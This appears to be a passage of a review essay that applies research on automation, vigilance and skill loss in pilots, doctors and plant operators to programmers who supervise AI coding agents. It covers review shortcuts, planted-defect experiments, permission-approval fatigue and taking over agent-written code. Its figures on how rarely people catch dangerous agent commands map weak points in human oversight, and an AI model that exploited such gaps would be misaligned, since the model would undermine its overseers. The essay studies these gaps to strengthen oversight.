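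The averages also hide differences between experiments. Four of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found no effect, and two found that awareness improved with automation. In one of these, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), the 30 participants also reported a higher workload as automation increased. Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should start by observing real systems instead.

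Short periods of automation may do no harm. In another experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992, people worked manually for ten minutes, had one of their three tasks automated for ten minutes, and then did it manually again. They performed it no worse than before, and no worse than people who had never had it automated. Ten minutes may be too little time to lose track of such a simple task.

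None of these experiments tests long-term skill. The participants had practised the manual task shortly before the machine took it over, so their difficulty in resuming it came from not knowing enough about the situation at that moment.

### Flying by hand

Airline pilots are the best-studied group of people who have supervised automation for years. A 2010 study by Ebbatson, Harris, Huddlestone and Sears, cited by Casner and colleagues, tested whether pilots of automated aircraft can still fly manually. In a simulator, 66 working airline pilots flew an approach by hand with one engine out and a crosswind.

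Ebbatson and colleagues measured how the pilots moved the controls as well as where the aircraft went. They used a Fourier transform, which separates a record of movement into slow and fast components, to tell a few well-judged corrections from a stream of small ones. The method reliably distinguished instructors from students. Bainbridge described a similar difference between experienced and inexperienced plant operators. The amount of hand-flying a pilot had done in the previous few weeks affected performance more than total flying experience did.

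Other studies of airline pilots found a similar pattern. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots flew a 45-minute approach and landing, and their performance depended on their level of practice and training. *Flying the Needles* compared short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers, and found that the long-haul pilots strayed further from the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or the time since flight school did. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that pilots flying on basic instruments performed below the standard required for their licence and had rated their skills more highly than their flying justified.

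In all the studies, pilots who had not flown by hand lately flew less precisely, but the studies do not isolate automation as the cause. Long-haul pilots get little practice partly because a ten-hour flight has only one landing, with or without an autopilot. Pilots who enjoy hand-flying may also practise more and have been better at it to begin with. Each study tested its pilots only once, so none shows how well they flew before.

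### Sixteen pilots and a missing map

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked which manual flying skills suffer under automation. They built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) survived surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly. But their mental arithmetic, memory for procedures, sense of where the aircraft was, and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

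Airline pilots never stop flying altogether, and they are supposed to check what the automation does. Casner and colleagues therefore expected pilots to keep their thinking skills if they followed the automation closely, and to lose them if they switched it on and thought about something else.

The researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each pilot spent about five hours in a full simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. Another 747 pilot sat alongside and carried out orders but gave no advice. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted how often each pilot strayed too far from the assigned course, speed or altitude. Every couple of minutes, they also asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated.

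The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. They flew the arrival with the autopilot on, with it off, and with neither the autopilot nor the *flight director*, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. With both off, they left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities, and they missed 15% of speed targets and 10% of altitude targets. With the autopilot on, the miss rates were 8% and 2%, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

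The worst result came during a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 with less automation. Lost skill doesn't explain this well, because the pilots did better when they had more to do themselves. They may have had trouble combining manual control with automated systems they normally used all together.

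The pilots did much worse at navigation. Instead of the flight management computer, which stores the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, they had to use radio beacons, which a pilot tunes and follows one after another. Of the 16 pilots, 15 tuned the first beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. Later, however, four failed to set the final approach course printed on their charts, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four missed a descent after reading the altitude off the chart and saying it aloud. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

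The pilots also had to deal with three instrument faults. The researchers had secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the problem | Let the fault affect the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
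| One heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots were good at noticing that something was odd and much worse at working out what to do about it. All five who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. In the airspeed failure, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose when the stall warning first went off, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

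Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the automation has to build a picture of the flight, rely on it and keep updating it, and that the worrying problems appeared in these tasks. That picture is very close to Bainbridge's working storage. But these pilots had been navigating without the computer for the whole exercise, rather than taking over suddenly after hours of watching, and they still lost track of the flight. They therefore seem to have become worse at building the picture.

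The thought reports support this to some extent. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, so mind-wandering statistically accounts for about 30% of the variation in those errors between pilots. The correlation with the number of stall warnings was higher, at 0.76. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots who let their thoughts drift whenever the automation is on lose the habit of following the flight. But the study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally control who daydreamed, so it is just as possible that some people are less attentive in any cockpit, automated or not.

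There are other reasons to be cautious about the split between manual and cognitive skills. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay sharp, though only two also turned off the flight director. None practised navigating by beacon alone. Hand-flying skills may therefore have lasted better partly because the pilots kept using them. It is also unclear whether hitting a speed target and hitting a turning point are equally difficult, and the decline is an inference because there was no earlier test of the same pilots. Still, Mengelkoch and colleagues tested people before and after, with no automation involved, and found the same split. Together, the two studies make it more credible than either would alone.

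### Air France 447 and the safety record

A similar airspeed failure occurred on a real flight on June 1, 2009, when ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled, and fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 report that the crew never recognised the stall and that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

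The accident shows that a take-over can fail in the way Bainbridge feared, with a sudden return to manual control, misleading instruments and very little time. It cannot show how often this happens, or whether pilots with more manual practice would have saved the aircraft. It also isn't a clear case of skill loss. If nobody had taught the crew to fly by hand at that altitude, they had never built the skill, and that problem needs a different remedy.

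Strauch, who retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, used a series of accidents to argue in 2017 that the issues Bainbridge raised were still unresolved after more than three decades of research and investigation. Bainbridge had recommended that operators regularly take manual control, and a lack of this practice contributed to one of the accidents. Simulators can replace some of that practice, but Strauch notes that Bainbridge had already recognized that nobody can program a fault that nobody has foreseen. Accident investigations provide useful detail about how people and automation fail together, but they are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew takes over from the autopilot and lands safely.

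Fatal accidents per flight have fallen a long way since the 1970s, as airliners became highly automated. Engines, weather radar, collision warnings and crew training also improved, so automation can't account for all of the decline. But skill loss among pilots hasn't slowed or reversed the decline, as it should have if it were as dangerous as the most pessimistic reading of Bainbridge implies. The most likely explanation is that automation prevents many ordinary errors and causes a smaller number of failed take-overs. An airline that gave up its autopilots to keep its pilots in practice would probably be less safe.

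### Doctors and accountants

The most discussed recent evidence is a 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy specialists by Budzyń and colleagues, which Lenharo (2026) describes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* The doctors, who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, received an AI system that marks possible adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, on the live image. They had it on some days but not on others. In the three months before the system was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% for colonoscopies done without the AI.

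If that fall is real, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one more patient for every 17 they examined without AI. The fall would also be much faster than any found in the studies of pilots. But the study was observational. It compared different patients at different times and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so changes in the patient mix or in how busy the clinics were could explain some of the difference. In June 2026, co-author Yuichi Mori was still calling for more studies to confirm the effect.

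Even if the AI caused the fall, it may not have damaged the doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. That describes complacency that persists without the AI. Someone who has practised a visual task thousands of times is unlikely to lose the ability within three months, but could easily get used to waiting for a marker on the screen. Testing the doctors after several weeks without the AI would help to separate these explanations, because attention should recover faster than lost skill.

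One group of accountants had used automation for much longer. Lenharo reports a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which the accountants lost access to an automated system after more than a decade and found that they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The study covers only one group, so it is weak evidence of how common such forgetting is. But accountants are a closer comparison for programmers than pilots are, because they do office work and had lost knowledge of procedures rather than speed or coordination.

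### Which premises held up

Bainbridge's premise about attention has the most experimental support of her eight, although she overstated it. People miss rare events more often the longer they watch, and busy people check a consistent machine less than they should. Experiments on take-over give reasonable support to her premise about current knowledge, but there are enough exceptions to show that the details of the task and the division of work matter.

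The evidence on long-term skill is mixed. Pilots who have not practised recently fly less precisely, which fits the claim that skill depends on use. But researchers have rarely tested the same professionals before and after years of automation, so the rate of decline is unknown. It probably differs a great deal between skills. The abilities to keep track of a situation, recall what comes next and diagnose a fault seem to fade before well-learned physical skills do. Supervisors in occupations that consist almost entirely of thinking may therefore be especially prone to losing skill.

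These studies barely test the premise about the next generation. All 16 of Casner's pilots had trained extensively to fly on raw instruments before they relied on a flight computer. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result about hand-flying might not apply to pilots with less of that training.

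## Can programmers notice an agent's rare mistakes?

Mackworth's volunteers had to catch a double jump of the pointer as it happened. A programmer reviewing a diff has an easier task in one respect, because the mistake stays on the screen while the programmer looks for it. Permission requests, however, arrive one after another while the agent works, and nearly all are harmless. Bainbridge's premise about attention may therefore apply better to approving actions than to reviewing code.

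### Developers rarely watch agents work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All used agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The developers described four forms of oversight. Before assigning a task, they set the agent's permissions and wrote standing instructions, which the researchers call *a priori control*. In *co-planning*, they drafted a plan with the agent and divided the task into small pieces. In *real-time monitoring*, they followed the agent's actions and reasoning as it worked, and stopped it if necessary. In *post hoc review*, they checked and corrected the finished result.

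The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work after it finished, and did very little real-time monitoring. Most didn't set out to read the agent's reasoning, and the few who opened the logs skimmed them. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. An agent finished each one quickly, so there was little to watch, and the developer could check the result afterwards.

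That arrangement avoids the vigilance problem because nobody has to keep watch. But it depends on tasks staying small, and the developers that Park and colleagues studied a year later often left their agents running while they did something else. Habits may also vary more than 17 interviews can show, especially since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Some of them may only have glanced at it between other tasks.

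Programmers who don't watch the agent work must rely on review to catch its mistakes, and the developers in the interviews found reviewing hard. There was a lot of code, and they understood it less well than their own. One compared reviewing it to reading somebody else's handwriting. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review the whole change again, because the agent might have altered something else. Some still read every line, especially in large existing systems, while others took shortcuts.

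### Four shortcuts and one bug

A small invented bug shows how the shortcuts can fail. An online shop offers free delivery on orders that come to $50 or more after discounts. A developer asks an agent to add this rule. The agent writes a plan that states the rule correctly, and then writes this code:

`if order.subtotal >= 50: delivery = 0`

In this shop's codebase, `subtotal` is the price before discounts and `total` is the price after them. A customer with $55 of goods and a $10 voucher pays $45 and still gets free delivery. The agent also writes two tests, one checking that a $30 order is charged for delivery and one checking that an $80 order is not. Neither order has a discount, so both tests pass. The shop loses money on some orders, and customers are unlikely to complain.

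The first shortcut Dhanorkar and colleagues found was trusting the plan as a record of what the agent did. Developers had put a lot of work into their plans, and a plan is quicker to read than code. One developer looked only at the plan and the end result, and didn't care what the agent did in between. In the shop, the plan is correct and the bug is in the code, so nobody could find it by reading the plan more carefully.

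Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This is true only if the tests cover everything the shop wants, and a test covers only a case that somebody thought of. An agent that misunderstood `subtotal` when it wrote the code will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies real examples in which agents' repairs passed their tests but were still insecure.

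A third shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's explanations and its summary for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a function that nobody needs, but the faulty line in the shop's code looks ordinary. Omissions are even harder to notice. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis distinguishes accepting an automated system's errors, such as a duplicated routine, from overlooking its omissions, such as a missing test. The shop's code needs a test with a discounted order, and nothing in the diff shows that this test is missing.

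Finally, developers trusted the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A newcomer to the shop's codebase could read the faulty line just as carefully and not know that `subtotal` excludes discounts.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though both could misread `subtotal` in the same way. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged, but 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed until afterwards.

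Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary for coping with more code than anyone can read, not as laziness. Each of the four catches some mistakes, but a single misunderstood requirement can get past all of them.

Agents often leave unusual cases for the supervisor to think of. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) collected changes to open-source projects that had overlooked an unusual case, which somebody fixed later, and gave agents the original tasks. On average, the agents completed the task and also handled the overlooked case only 14.8% of the time. When the case was described to them, they succeeded 91.2% of the time. The study deliberately used cases that had already been missed once, so the lower figure doesn't show how often agents write faulty code. But the results suggest that the difficult part is thinking of the case, since agents can usually handle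 it once somebody mentions it.

### What people caught when researchers planted defects

Few researchers have planted defects in an agent's code and counted how many people caught them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. Its 36 participants, who had an average age of 25 and at least basic knowledge of Python, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

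Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had results, or 39%. The rate varied greatly by task. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program in which the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", causing it to merge back-to-back classes.

People who rated themselves as better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold more widely, people detect defects because they know programming, and using agents a lot doesn't teach them to.

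Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people had done in each task before handing in the code. Their counts show where the 43 failures occurred.

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the given example or telling the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
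| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

People went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most of these failures don't look like lapses of vigilance. Over half of the failures came after checks that were too general to expose the defect. In the billing task, rerunning the given example might show nothing wrong, but a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, someone checking the online shop has to think of trying an order with a discount.

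People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference does not show that slowing down would help.

The participants were also overconfident. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

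A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have restored their trust, which would fit the complacency experiments. But only six people had that sequence of tasks, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

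Feedback seems to have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects in that round, and they fixed 51% in the next. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement.

The experiment did not really test rare mistakes, because the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks. People would probably do worse if only one change in a hundred had a defect. But the tasks were short and unimportant, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. The experiment also had no group reviewing code written by people. Programmers miss bugs in their colleagues' work too, so it is unclear how many of the 43 failures had anything to do with AI.

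Professional developers also miss problems they have reason to look for. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 of them worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess the security of their code. Only a few explicitly considered security when working with Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. The researchers had not planted these mistakes, so the study does not give a detection rate.

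*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, suggests that when they used AI assistants, they left thinking about security until the review. Programmers traditionally did this while writing the code. Someone who misses a problem in review may therefore have had no earlier chance to notice it.

### Approving one request after another

Permission requests look much more like Mackworth's clock. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, an ordinary permission request was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

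The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it concerned permission requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline over the session looks like a vigilance effect, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous request. Testers who clicked through requests without reading them may have reached 50 soonest. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests in its own product with an automatic check. The 13.6% rate is still poor, but it might be higher among people protecting their own files.

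In everyday use, people refuse very few permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%. Many users also avoid some or all requests. In June, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

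The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is some evidence against Friedrichsen's worry that people would approve long plans without checking them carefully. But a user may reject a plan because it prompts a better idea, and the figure doesn't measure how many serious mistakes the approved plans contained.

Wu and colleagues found that, of the 105 developers who reported carefully reviewing most or all of the agent's code, 61% also reported often approving at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Careful code review does not make up for approving actions without looking closely, because a command can delete data, or an agent can read a password, without leaving a trace in the diff.

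The share of developers who often approved agents' requests without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. Developers who read diffs were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less closely, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

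Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy reliance on agents might still explain it, since people who delegate more may also follow news about agents more closely, so the result does not show that warning people makes them careless.

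Supervising agents was also tiring. Although 83% of the developers said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated this demanding was reviewing code they had not written (59%). Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to admit this. This pattern resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in people doing several tasks at once.

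All of this is self-reported, and Wu and colleagues stress that quick approval is not necessarily a mistake. For example, a programmer doesn't need to think hard before letting an agent run a familiar set of tests for the tenth time.

### Complacency or sensible trust?

An approval rate of 97% is compatible with both. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect supervisor approves 97 of them. Whether it is worth reading a request closely depends on what the reading can prevent:

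p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the supervisor would catch it by reading, L is the cost of the harm and c is the cost of the time spent reading. Suppose that one command in 1,000 does $500 of damage and that a careful reader would catch 80% of these. Reading a command then saves 40 cents on average. If it takes 30 seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, it costs 50 cents, so it makes sense to approve without reading. If the damage would be $50,000, reading saves $40 and is clearly worthwhile.

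A sensible supervisor would check the agent's work more when the stakes are higher or the agent is less reliable, while a complacent one would check too little in those cases without realising it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that users' trust in agents is sensible. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

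The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, took the same data to mean that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but users still didn't interrupt the agent in nine turns out of ten. Some of the increase may occur because users who have switched off permission requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, and have to interrupt it instead. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the average beginner from the start.

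About a third of the interruptions added missing technical information or corrected the agent, so experienced users were evidently paying some attention. But interruptions reveal only the problems users noticed. Measuring how well they supervised would also require counting the mistakes they missed.

Trust in agents' code may often be reasonable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests, which are changes submitted for review before they join a codebase, from agents and programmers. In every period it examined, the agents' accepted pull requests led to bugs less often than the programmers' did, although the difference was statistically significant in only one period. The agents may have done better because they had easier tasks or because reviewers filtered out the agents' worst work.

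Reviewers seem to take agents' code seriously, at least when they discuss it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which could mean either that they checked it more closely or that it needed more correction. However, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agents' pull requests to popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents alone had reviewed most of the rest. Only about one in six pull requests had a recorded review by a person, although project maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

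Other findings suggest complacency. Developers were rightly more careful with secret files than with internet access, but those working on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Most participants in the planted-defect experiment were also confident in code that was wrong, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly accepted a risk to save time.

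Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 AI users suggest that people skip checks both knowingly and without realising it. One interviewee knew they were skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when they were busy, they might not realise they were doing it.

Anthropic reports how often its testers refused harmful requests but not how often they refused harmless ones. Their low refusal rate for harmful requests could therefore reflect either poor sensitivity or a strict criterion. Distinguishing the two by calculating d′ requires both rates for the same people, which companies with access to usage logs could collect.

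A better experiment would plant harmless defects in programmers' own projects, with their consent, and vary how often the defects appeared and how much damage they would have done if real. If the programmers' trust is sensible, they should check more closely when the agent makes more mistakes or when its mistakes could do more damage. In Parasuraman's flight simulator, when the computer's reliability stayed constant, people did not catch significantly more failures at a lower level of reliability than at a higher one. A similar result with coding agents would be strong evidence of complacency.

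## Can programmers take over code that an agent wrote?

A supervisor who notices a mistake can usually ask the agent to correct it. But sometimes the agent keeps failing, and the supervisor has to edit the code by hand. Bainbridge's premise about working storage suggests that this will be difficult, because the supervisor hasn't built a mental picture of the code by writing it.

### A program as its authors' understanding

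In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made an argument about software similar to Bainbridge's. He thought the main product of programming is the knowledge that programmers build up as they work, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge the *theory* of the program. Programmers who have it can explain how each part of the code relates to the outside world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to fit in a change.

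Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the original team, but several of their major proposals made no use of features that the compiler already had and that its documentation described at length. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

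Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and recommended that a new team rewrite the program from scratch. His conclusion rests on two cases that he had seen or heard about first-hand, and programmers do inherit other people's code and get it to work. The compiler example better supports the weaker claim that newcomers can make working changes that gradually spoil the design.

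A programmer's theory of a program, in Naur's sense, is broader than an operator's working storage, in Bainbridge's sense, and stays accurate for longer. An operator's knowledge of a steel furnace's current state goes out of date within hours, whereas code stays the same until somebody edits it. But agents may edit it many times a day, so a supervisor's knowledge of the code can go out of date too.

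### Cognitive debt

Storey (2026), a software engineering researcher, used Naur's idea to explain why a team of students on an entrepreneurship course struggled to change their own software. They had been adding features quickly, but by the seventh or eighth week they could not make even simple changes without breaking something. The team blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

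Storey called this *cognitive debt*, a term that was already spreading among programmers. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she defines it as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. The name is modelled on *technical debt*, the future cost of shortcuts in the code. Other researchers also apply the term to individuals, and this is the relevant sense for a supervisor who has to take over. It means the gap between what someone understands about a program and what they need to understand for a particular task.

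The student team illustrates cognitive debt well but is weak evidence that AI causes it. Storey doesn't say how much of the students' code was generated by AI, and teams in a hurry could lose track of their own designs long before AI. One practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) says that cognitive debt "is not an AI problem" but a bad engineering practice that AI makes worse.

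Storey's explanation is easier to test. She argues that writing code, even messy code, forces programmers to form at least a partial mental model of it, but they can accept generated code without forming one.

### Building a game with an agent or a chatbot

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students at two American colleges. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly gave each student one of two AI systems, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and summarized what it had done. Students could accept or reject its edits. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only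 general syntax help, in snippets of five lines or fewer, so students had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they couldn't see except for short extracts in some of the questions. A language model tailored the questions to each student's code, and the researchers checked samples of them. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game by adding a win for taking all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone could use only the chatbot for this part, so the agent users had to take over code that the agent had written.

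The agent users completed the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less. The effect size, Cohen's d, was above 0.8. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.8 means that about 79% of the chatbot users understood their code better than the average agent user did. The gap varied widely between types of question.

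| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was in recognising snippets, where guessing would give 50%. The agent users hardly recognised their code. But this matters little when taking over code, because the two snippets do the same thing and a programmer can open the file to see which one is there. A programmer who doesn't know what a piece of code is for has a more serious problem.

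The last type of question is closest to what a programmer needs when changing code, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The first explanation is not very convincing, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. However, each student answered at most three of these questions, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

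Reading the agent's edits may have helped a little. Students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who sent the next prompt without reviewing the changes. But each group had only six or seven students, and the first group had also done better on a web programming quiz beforehand. They still scored below the chatbot users' average of about 84%.

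### Did the agent users find it harder to extend their game?

The agent users did slightly better on the extension task. After adjusting for students' background knowledge, they scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether delegating the first task helped or hurt students' performance when they took over the code.

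The result reversed when Balepur and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the first task. This means comparing students whose first versions were about equally good. Suppose that an agent user and a chatbot user both met 12 of the 15 requirements. According to the adjusted comparison, the chatbot user would then tend to do better on the extension. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent gave students a better starting point but left them less able to build on it. Their model divides the difference in extension scores between the groups, in percentage points, as follows:

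17.7 (better first version) − 20.4 (weaker understanding) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8

The explanation is plausible, but the adjusted comparison needs careful interpretation because the AI system people used affected their first-task accuracy. Nearly all the agent users did well on the first task, including those who knew little about web programming. A chatbot user who did equally well was probably an unusually good programmer. The adjustment therefore compares ordinary agent users with some of the best chatbot users, who might have done better on the extension anyway. The researchers also adjusted for scores on the background quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions cannot measure everything that makes someone good at the task.

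In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) similarly did not control for time spent, even though their AI users finished sooner, because the AI had itself affected how long people took. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start of an experiment, but adjusting for something that happens afterwards can make them unequal again.

The scoring also linked the two tasks, because students whose games had no code for detecting a win automatically lost the points for the four-corner rule. Some chatbot users may therefore have scored badly on the extension because they had not finished the first task, even if they understood what they had written.

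A company that wants to know whether its programmers can take over after using an agent should look at the unadjusted result, since a better first version is one of the benefits of using an agent. The adjusted result is some evidence that, given the same code, somebody who understands it better can extend it better. That is a reason for concern if the agent's first version isn't better, for example because its design is faulty.

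### Finding faults in code one wrote, generated or never saw

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared generated code with self-written and unfamiliar code. The 35 participants, who were students, university staff and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method alone and produced another with an AI chat. For the third, unfamiliar method, they read only the task description. The researchers then planted small faults in all three methods, such as a reversed condition or a plus changed to a minus, and asked the participants, without advance warning, to find them.

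| | Self-written | Generated with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
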